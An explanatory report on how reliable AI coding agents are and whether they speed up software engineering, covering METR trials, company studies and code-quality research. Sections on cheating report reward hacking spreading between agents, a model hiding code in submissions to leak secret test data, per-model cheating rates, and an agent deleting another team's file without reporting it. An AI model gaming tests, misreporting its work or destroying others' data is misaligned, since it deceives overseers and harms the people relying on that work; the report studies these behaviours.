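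| Number of steps | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

The agent's chance of success drops to 50% after 69 steps without the automatic test, and after about 693 steps with it. A good automatic test can therefore let an agent complete longer tasks even if the underlying model has not improved.

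Real steps are not independent, so the true success rate can be higher or lower than the calculation suggests. Errors may be concentrated in a few runs. If an agent misunderstands its instructions in one run out of 100 and gets every step of that run wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other 99, its error rate is 1% per step but it still succeeds 99% of the time. GPT-5's results suggest that errors are also concentrated in certain tasks, since random slips would rarely make an agent fail some tasks every time and solve others of similar length every time.

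A check may also miss an error because it is based on the same misunderstanding. At the online shop with the missing gift card refunds, an agent that wrongly sends the whole refund to the bank card may also write a test that expects it to go there. Suppose half of all errors escape the check for this reason, and the check catches nine in ten of the others. The remaining error rate is 0.55% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps is about 58%, compared with 90% if the check caught nine in ten of all errors.

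When several agents work together, one agent's cheating can spread to the rest. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, studied agents that cheated to pass an automated check. The experiments used six leading models and more than 20,000 agents, and each agent could see a shared record of its teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 94% did.

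Rejecting the cheat gave only limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned a cheat down. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. So a company that gives a project to 100 agents can't assume it has 100 separate chances of spotting a shortcut.

### Cheating

Cheating also makes it hard to measure a model's capability. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found so much cheating that it could not produce a trustworthy time horizon. METR (2026) reported that in some tasks the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and that in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

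METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. R&D World reports that METR also tried discarding them and got 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

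Later models vary greatly in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan has tested 20 models on ordinary tasks that offer a chance to cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

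Some of this cheating would harm other people's work as well as produce a false result. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that Gray Swan asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

Some models have low cheating rates, so using agents doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. A low rate doesn't mean that a model completes more tasks, because an agent that admits it couldn't finish a task hasn't cheated. The rates may also differ outside Gray Swan's scenarios. METR believes the wording of the instructions influences how often a model cheats.

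Cheating by AI agents can be hard to detect after a test. NIST, the US government's standards agency, looked for cheating in the records of earlier tests. In one kind, called solution contamination, an agent solves a task using information it wouldn't have in the realistic setting the test is meant to imitate. NIST found an example on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which agents fix bugs from real open-source projects. People confirmed each case NIST reported, but the agency warns that its search may have missed others.

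### Passing the tests and being accepted

An agent can pass every test without cheating and still write unacceptable code. Tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to check. A colleague reviewing the code may also ask whether it is readable, whether it repeats existing code, and whether anyone will be able to adapt it later. For example, an agent could fix the missing gift card refunds by copying the entire payment procedure and changing one line. Every test would pass, but engineers would then have to update two procedures whenever the shop changed its payment company.

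METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when it scores their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Time horizons based on those tests therefore probably overstate how much work a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to merge, would accept without revision. A rejected change may still be useful, though, because a reviewer may want only a clearer name or an extra test, which the agent could supply in a few minutes.

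Training may widen the gap between passing a test and doing acceptable work. Companies train models extensively by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks that a program can mark. Any automatically marked benchmark resembles this training, as a researcher writing for METR explains, so it is hard to build one that does not overestimate how well models will do at real work.

AI models do worse on tests that rely on human judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included some of these tests. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is ordinary software engineering, but engineers also make decisions that no test can check, such as which of two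 designs will be easier to maintain.

The research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Because the tasks came from a research organisation, the result doesn't directly measure how often software maintainers would accept AI changes.

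### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports its estimates of how often agents finish a task without human help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

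Agents' success rates varied widely by type of task. From August to mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. Even inside a leading AI company, writing code can be one of the things agents do less reliably.

These rates are not directly comparable with a time horizon of about a week, though they look low beside it. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. OpenAI's researchers assign work from ongoing projects, where an agent may need to know about earlier decisions or ask what the researcher wants. If someone has to step in, OpenAI doesn't count the task as a success, even if most of the agent's work is usable.

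The improvement since March is also uncertain. OpenAI cautions that its figures do not isolate changes in capability, and researchers may have changed what they delegated as agents got better. The improvement would look too small if researchers gave agents harder tasks, and too large if they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers still complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. But in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

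These answers are compatible if checking an agent's work takes much less time than doing it. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher has to start over when it fails, trying the agent first takes an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours. At 25%, the success rate for inference and serving code, the average is 2.75 hours, which saves only 15 minutes.

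This calculation assumes that the researcher notices every failure. If nobody checks, the agent's mistakes take effect immediately. Rabanser and colleagues argue that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reviewed their suggestions first. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

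## Do AI tools make individual software engineers faster?

As of late 2026, AI tools probably make most software engineers faster, but nobody has a reliable figure for how much. In the best-known trial, experienced programmers took longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, but believed they had worked faster. Later evidence points to a speedup, but many programmers now refuse to work without AI, which makes a fair comparison hard to arrange.

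### METR's early-2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial, an experiment in which chance decides which people or tasks get the AI tool. It recruited 16 developers of open-source software, whose code is public and open to outside contributions (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for accepting changes.

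Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they worked on each task, including revisions after code review. METR paid them $150 an hour.

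Each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers could not easily distort the comparison. They also defined their tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not make them look more productive merely by writing longer code or splitting one change into several.

The developers completed 246 tasks that took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder by chance, and the researchers corrected for this using the developers' own predictions.

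The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had shortened them by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, a developer with AI would need about 119 minutes but believe that AI had cut the time to 80. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%. Although the developers misjudged the effect of AI, they were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones, since their predicted and actual times had a correlation of about 0.6.

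The trial is only moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down, because the confidence interval nearly reaches zero. It is much stronger evidence that AI did not save them the 20% of their time they thought it had.

### Why the developers were slower

In screen recordings of 74 tasks, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information when they used AI. They spent a larger share writing instructions, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible on the screen.

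Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it did not help. They also knew their projects extremely well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The tools performed poorly on large, old programs. They were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported having to make major changes to its code. Finally, the AI lacked the developers' tacit knowledge of the project.

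A common objection to the trial is that the developers were inexperienced with the tools, since only 44% had used Cursor before. But those who had used it slowed down about as much as the others, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. They caution that 16 developers are too few to settle questions about subgroups and call their evidence on causes speculative.

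One participant maintains jsdom, an imitation of a web browser that many programmers use for automated testing. Working at weekends, the maintainer completed nine tasks with AI and ten without it. Tests written by the AI didn't follow the project's conventions, despite many examples in neighbouring folders. Google's Gemini kept adding a value that isn't in the official web standard, and produced arguments for it when the maintainer corrected it. Work without AI was uneventful, since the maintainer was just writing code in a familiar program.

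The maintainer still found some repetitive work more engaging with AI, because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game. Some other developers said AI made their work less tiring. This may help explain why developers felt faster, since it is easy to mistake less effort for less time.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming, because they think AI could still save a lot of time in small new projects or for people working on code they don't know. The tools have also changed greatly since the trial, which began when Claude Code was only a preview. The jsdom maintainer, who worked with one agent on one task at a time, thought running several in parallel would be more promising, because a stuck agent matters less if the programmer is busy reviewing another's work.

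### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the data were too unreliable to show how much AI was helping.

The 57 participants were 10 developers from the first trial and 47 new ones, some of whom worked on smaller or newer projects. They completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes that AI saved time.

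Some of the change from +19% to −18% in less than a year may be real progress, but the two figures come from different groups, because 6 of the original 16 developers did not take part again.

### Why METR distrusts the second result

Assigning tasks by coin flip makes the tasks done with AI comparable to those done without it, but only for the tasks developers submit and the developers who agree to take part. Participants had to agree to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI. In early 2025 this was a small sacrifice, but by the end of the year many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex and did not want to give them up.

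Some developers declined to participate or dropped out for this reason. They were probably the ones who expected the most from AI. If they were right about how much it helped them, their absence makes the average gain look too small.

Developers who did take part could also hold tasks back. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Withholding such tasks also makes the gain look too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take two hours each by hand, and AI shortens six of them to 1.9 hours and the other four to one hour. All ten would take 15.4 hours with AI instead of 20, a saving of 23%. If the developer withholds those four, METR will measure a saving of only 5%.

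METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Lower pay gives people less reason to work without AI, so the cut probably worsened both kinds of selection and lowered the measured gain further.

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the finished ones would make work without AI look faster than it is, and the study would again underestimate the benefit of AI.

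Parallel agents caused a different problem, because a developer who starts an agent on one task and then works on another has to decide how to divide the time between them. AI looks slower than it is if the developer counts all the time the agent was running, and faster if they forget the minutes spent supervising it. Differences in quality could also distort the results. Some developers said that their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI. Extra tests or documentation written with AI would hide some of the time saved, while careless work would exaggerate it.

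METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain. It also thinks AI was probably saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but bases this partly on conversations with participants. METR's first trial is a reason to be careful with such impressions.

The pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how much the missing tasks could change the result. Across all participants, AI reduced the time per task by about 6%. The reduction was 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable ones in the data. This gave a gain of about 20%.

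TFD uses assumptions that favour a large gain and does not present 20% as a best guess. The true gain could still be higher, because the missing tasks could be unlike anything in the data. For example, one of them might take 2 hours instead of 20, a saving of 90%.

### Trials in companies

METR's first result surprised people partly because earlier trials had mostly found that AI helped. Sida Peng and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a basic web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, were 56% faster, according to Becker and colleagues. The programmers could see the automatic tests their server had to pass, and models had probably been trained on a lot of similar code. Elise Paradis and colleagues (2024) found a 21% speedup in a company trial, also on an artificial task.

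In the largest trials, Zheyuan Cui and colleagues studied 4,867 developers doing everyday work at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large American company. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), developers with AI completed 26% more tasks. If the tasks stayed the same size, that amounts to about 21% less time per task. Access to Copilot raised weekly pull requests by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft, but by only 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

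Counting pull requests can overstate how much developers get done, a problem METR's method avoids. If AI encourages developers to split one change into two, their output appears to double although they have done the same work. But Cui and colleagues studied about 300 times as many people as METR did in its first trial, and the developers were doing their normal jobs.

| Trial | Participants | Work | Main AI tool | Result with AI |
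|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Programmers given a set exercise | A basic web server | GitHub Copilot | 56% faster |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers | Everyday work | GitHub Copilot | 26% more tasks completed |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 experienced open-source developers | 246 tasks in their own projects | Cursor with Claude | 19% more time per task |
| METR, late 2025 | 57 open-source developers | Over 800 tasks in their own projects | Newer tools, including agents | 18% less time (returning developers), 4% less (new ones) |

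Differences in developers' experience help reconcile the company trials with METR's first trial. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes the 26% gain as concentrated among junior developers, with little or no measurable speedup for senior developers who knew their code. METR recruited only senior developers who knew their code. Asking AI how a program works can save a newcomer hours, but it is less useful to someone who has maintained that program for five years.

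Some company studies do not compare people with and without AI on the same terms. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) lists a Copilot trial with 126 engineers at the business-data company Zoominfo, which reported a median time saving of 20%. Other studies have counted lines of code or asked developers how satisfied they were. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed this research in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, though a typical study used only five. They think AI assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support one conclusion for all settings. Because the studies measure such different things, an average of their published percentages would mean little.

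### A trial in which everyone used AI

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a small trial that didn't require anyone to work without AI. Researchers gave all the participants the same task and randomly assigned each one an AI model to use. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is extra training for an existing AI model.

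People using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using its older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so Fable 5 made them about 1.8 times as fast as Opus 4.6 users. Participants could not withhold the task, and because both groups used AI, they had no reason to refuse to take part for fear of losing access to it.

The trial did not compare either group with people working by hand. If using Opus 4.6 was no slower than working by hand, then Fable 5 made people at least 1.8 times as fast as they would have been by hand on this task. Making a script run faster also suits AI agents unusually well, because they can time each attempt and immediately see whether the script is faster. The result is good evidence that newer models can save engineers time compared with older ones, but the gain may be smaller on tasks whose results are harder to measure.

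### What engineers report

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can include people who would never agree to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. The median estimate for the value of their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question's wording.

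Under one wording of the question, respondents estimated the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month's access to AI tools, although METR considers this figure weak evidence.

The survey probably overrepresents people with strong opinions about AI, since only about 2% of those METR emailed took part. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two questions. It found public examples of work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected.

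Developers' reports of how much time AI saves them can change quickly. Atlassian (2025), which sells software for managing programming teams, surveyed 3,500 developers and managers and reported that 68% of developers saved more than ten hours a week with AI. A year later, only 26% reported saving ten hours or more, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

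Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026) reports that 87% of the developers surveyed said AI helped them write and deliver code faster, while 65% said reviewing AI-generated code took extra work. About half also said searching for information and attending meetings slowed them down. An engineer can write code much faster and still save few hours a week if coding was only a small part of the job, or if the time saved is spent on reviewing.

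The fall from 68% to 26% could have happened even if the tools did not get worse. The second survey was smaller, with just over 1,500 respondents, and may have reached different kinds of people. Respondents also have to imagine the same week without AI, which may become harder as they get used to having it.

### Felt speed, measured speed and value

Felt speed is how much faster people think AI makes them. Measured speed is how much less time they take to complete comparable work with AI. Value is how much more useful AI makes their work. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that studies of developer productivity most often rely on developers' own reports, which may not match what they release.

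Value differs from speed because people change what they do when some tasks take less time. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who, without AI, spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but does not help with documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so produces four documents and eight pull requests.

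The gain depends on which day's work one considers:

- The old day's work took eight hours and would now take six, so the engineer is 33% faster (8 ÷ 6).
- The new day's work takes eight hours and would have taken 12 without AI, so the engineer is 50% faster (12 ÷ 8).
- If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

This formula for value assumes that documents and pull requests are worth most in combination. METR shows that the increase in value lies between the two speed figures if people choose their tasks to produce the most value and know how much AI helps with each. The gaps between these three figures widen as AI improves. If a pull request that used to take five hours now takes one, the gains become 67% for the old work, 200% for the new work and 124% for value.

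METR uses the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. For example, a researcher might spend an hour with an agent building an interactive chart that would have taken a week by hand, but the chart may add almost nothing to the project. An engineer who correctly reports working three times faster may therefore be producing much less than three times as much value. Individual gains may shrink further at the level of a company, since Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that faster coding did not fully translate into more software.

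However, changes in the mix of tasks cannot explain the gap between the developers' estimates and the measured result in METR's first trial. The developers chose their tasks before random assignment and later estimated the effect of AI on those same tasks. They estimated that AI had reduced the time they took by 20%, but the trial found that it had increased it by 19%. Asking engineers about value instead of speed would not remove that kind of error, because they would still have to judge what they could have done without AI.

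## Does faster coding produce more software, or better software?

Companies that adopt AI agents write considerably more code, but researchers have found much smaller increases in the software they finish and release. This is partly because people still have to review the extra code. The evidence on quality is mixed. Several studies found that changes written by agents cause about as much trouble as changes written by people, while another found more bug fixes and security weaknesses. Teams also merge many more changes, so total faults can rise even if each change is no worse.

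### What happened at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton of Harvard University tracked code from when engineers wrote it until it reached customers. The August 2026 version of their study covers 718 firms and about 300 million work events between January 2021 and March 2026. These events include code changes, meetings, and entries in Jira, a task-tracking program. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams. Jellyfish therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, but it reviewed the manuscript only for confidential information.

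Chen and Stratton use a method called staggered difference-in-differences. They measure how output changed at firms that adopted AI, and subtract the change over the same months at firms that adopted it later or not at all. Suppose one firm merges 100 pull requests a month before adopting an agent and 130 afterwards, while a similar firm without an agent goes from 100 to 108. The first firm would probably have gained about 8 anyway, so the agent's estimated effect is the other 22. "Staggered" means firms adopt at different times, which allows many such comparisons.

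The method assumes that without AI, output would have followed similar paths at both groups of firms. If firms tended to buy agents just as they began a big new project, the estimate of AI's effect would wrongly include the extra work from that project. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long a firm takes to complete legal approval, security checks and pilots, which probably has little to do with how fast it is growing. This is plausible, but firms were not randomly assigned to get AI, as tasks were in METR's trials.

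| Measure | Effect of coding assistants | Effect of coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Finished Jira issues (pieces of work released to customers) | Small rise (not significant) | Small rise (not significant) |
| Finished epics (whole projects or features) | Small rise (not significant) | Small rise (not significant) |

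Agents may have increased the amount of finished work even though the result wasn't statistically significant. Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase above 12%, but not one of 5% or 10%. All the figures are averages for whole firms, including engineers who rarely used the tools, so regular users probably gained more.

If AI led teams to take on larger issues, the number of finished issues would understate their progress. Chen and Stratton checked for this by training a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and the average predicted time did not change.

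### The review bottleneck

Chen and Stratton attribute much of the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and asked for revisions to a larger share of changes. An agent can write a change in minutes, but a colleague still has to understand it before approving it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The median pull request had also grown from 35 to 61 lines, so developers had not reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

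The company's number of pull requests had roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them had risen by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company handled the extra pull requests mostly with automatic review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented less often when they did review. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

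He and colleagues estimate that developers' own use of AI made them about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. The rest of the increase came at about the same time for all developers, and the researchers can't tell how much of it was due to AI. They consider the company an unusually favourable case. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44% in newer parts of the code but by only about 12% in parts begun before 2022, and the smaller figure was not statistically significant.

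Engineers elsewhere describe the same shift. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team down any more. According to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*, she named verification, code review and security as the new constraints. Automatic review is also spreading. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's figure that more than one in five reviews on its platform involves an agent.

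### How much a partial speed-up saves

Review limits the gains from faster coding partly because writing code isn't most of the work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25% to 35% of software development. The rest includes understanding requirements, reviewing, debugging and attending meetings.

Suppose a feature takes 100 hours of work, 30 of them coding. If AI makes coding twice as fast, those 30 hours become 15, and the total falls to 85 hours. The team can then finish about 18% more features in the same time (100 ÷ 85). In general, if coding is a share *p* of the work and becomes *s* times as fast, the work takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* times as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

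| What changes | Hours per feature | Extra features in the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Coding becomes twice as fast | 85 | 18% |
| Coding becomes twice as fast, but review takes 10 hours longer | 95 | 5% |
| Coding becomes instant | 70 | 43% |
| Coding and another 30 hours of testing, debugging and review become twice as fast | 70 | 43% |

Agents that also test and review code can make a large difference. In a 100-hour project with 30 hours of coding and 30 of testing and review, doubling the speed of those 60 hours saves as much time as making the coding instant. The other 40 hours, spent on decisions such as what to build, then become the main limit. Automatic review may also miss some of the coding agent's errors.

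Amdahl's law helps to explain Chen and Stratton's result. If coding was 30% of the work and agents made it 30% faster, a 100-hour project would take about 93 hours, so a firm could build about 7% more features in the same time. That is smaller than the 12% gain they could rule out, so agents could help a firm without producing a gain large enough for the study to detect.

The hours spent working on a change also differ from the time a customer waits for it. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) illustrates this with Little's law, by which the average time a change takes equals the number in progress divided by the number finished per week. A team that has 20 changes in progress and finishes 10 a week takes an average of two weeks per change. If AI lets the team have 40 in progress but it still finishes only 10 a week, the average rises to four weeks.

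### From code to releases and users

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They combined public activity with usage records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells its Copilot tools. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but releases by only 20%.

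These increases are much larger than Chen and Stratton's, probably in part because Demirer and colleagues measured individual users of the tools rather than whole firms. The gap between code and releases is also larger. Lines of code are a particularly poor measure of progress with AI, since agents may repeat existing code.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort. The higher the value, the more extra code could make up for a shortage of people.

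A simplified one-stage version shows what 0.25 means. Let *c* be the amount of code and *h* the amount of human effort, weighted equally, so that output is ((*c*⁻³ + *h*⁻³)/2)^(−1/3). If both start at 1, doubling only the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. A reviewing agent that needed less human help would loosen this limit.

Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces and found a sharp increase since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, a smaller one in Google Play, and little change on SourceForge. Total use of new programs in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The additional programs may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The researchers could not measure software that companies build for internal use, which may be valuable even if it has only ten users.

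There are also less discouraging explanations for the gap. In a commentary on an earlier version of Chen and Stratton's study, Jellyfish suggested that engineers may spend the time they save on testing and cleaning up old code, work that would not appear as new features. Companies may also be using AI mainly for low-risk work, or may need more time to reorganise around it. The company that He and colleagues studied reached its target only in the tenth month.

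### More faults in total, or more faults per change?

Suppose a team used to merge 100 changes a month, five of which caused faults, and now merges 200, eight of which do. The fault rate has fallen from 5% to 4%, but customers encounter three more faults a month. The rate is the better measure for deciding whether to trust an agent with a change, but the total matters more to customers and on-call engineers.

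Something similar happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. They estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer opened on average 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. Reverts therefore fell by about 22% as a share of all changes (1.4 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.78). They see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but caution that reverts do not capture every defect or outage, or whether code has become harder to maintain.

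*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests by agents and people in public projects, and found reverts within 90 days of merging for 11.5% of the human ones. The rate was 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin, an agent designed to work with little supervision. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ clearly from people. Kraishan looked for reverts in the file that each pull request had changed most, so some of the reverts may have undone other work. People may also have given the agents different tasks from the ones they did themselves, and all the pull requests date from July 2025 or earlier.

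Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all in Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not significant.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) was less favourable. It tracked the lines that agents and people added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Later changes replaced or deleted both kinds of line at similar rates, but more of the changes to agents' lines were bug fixes. Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human ones. Overall, the rate of bug fixes was 49% higher for agents' code (confidence interval 5% to 112%).

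These studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) applied five published methods to one set of projects and could change each method's result by changing a single choice. They found that Xia and Miller's result about corrections depends on how researchers decide which later changes were bug fixes. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgements (kappa 0.38), while AI models reached about 0.7, close to the agreement between two people. Xia and Miller used rules, with an AI model for unclear cases. Their own check of 100 changes gave a kappa of 0.94, so their labels may have been better than simple rules usually produce.

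The public data don't show that agents' code is generally worse once a project has accepted it, but they do show large differences between agents and between projects. They are weak evidence about changes that nobody reviewed. Xia and Miller found that where the share of pull requests merged without review was 10 percentage points higher, agents' lines needed changing about 6% more often relative to human lines. But the six project characteristics they examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects, so other differences must matter far more.

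### Security and maintainability

Xia and Miller also ran an automatic security scanner on each change. Agents introduced 1.14 times as many warnings per line of code as people did, and 1.51 times as many serious warnings. Agents' changes to a project's dependencies, the outside programs it relies on, also brought in slightly more known vulnerabilities than people's changes did.

Kraishan found the opposite with a simpler search for eight kinds of suspicious code, such as passwords written into a program. They appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so it had far more code that could contain a weakness. Neither method can confirm that an attacker could exploit the code it flags. Xia and Miller's data are more recent and their scanner is more thorough, so their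 result deserves somewhat more weight.

Maintainability is harder to measure because problems may appear only years later. Xia and Miller describe an earlier study of 807 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor. Development sped up temporarily, but lasting increases in complexity and automatic quality warnings eventually slowed the projects down. However, He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues (2026) that found no maintainability penalty when new developers worked on code that others had written with AI.

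An experiment of that kind can show whether someone unfamiliar with the code can modify it, but not what happens after years of rapid additions. Xia and Miller found that when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a change made the following month was a correction were about 8% higher. This suggests that repair work may accumulate, though projects with more agent code may differ in other ways.

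### What delivery records show

The largest and most recent data come from companies that sell tools to engineering teams. These companies record failed releases and outages that academic researchers can't see in public code. But they benefit when managers worry about AI-written code and buy products to test or measure it. Their reports also usually lack a comparison as strong as Chen and Stratton's.

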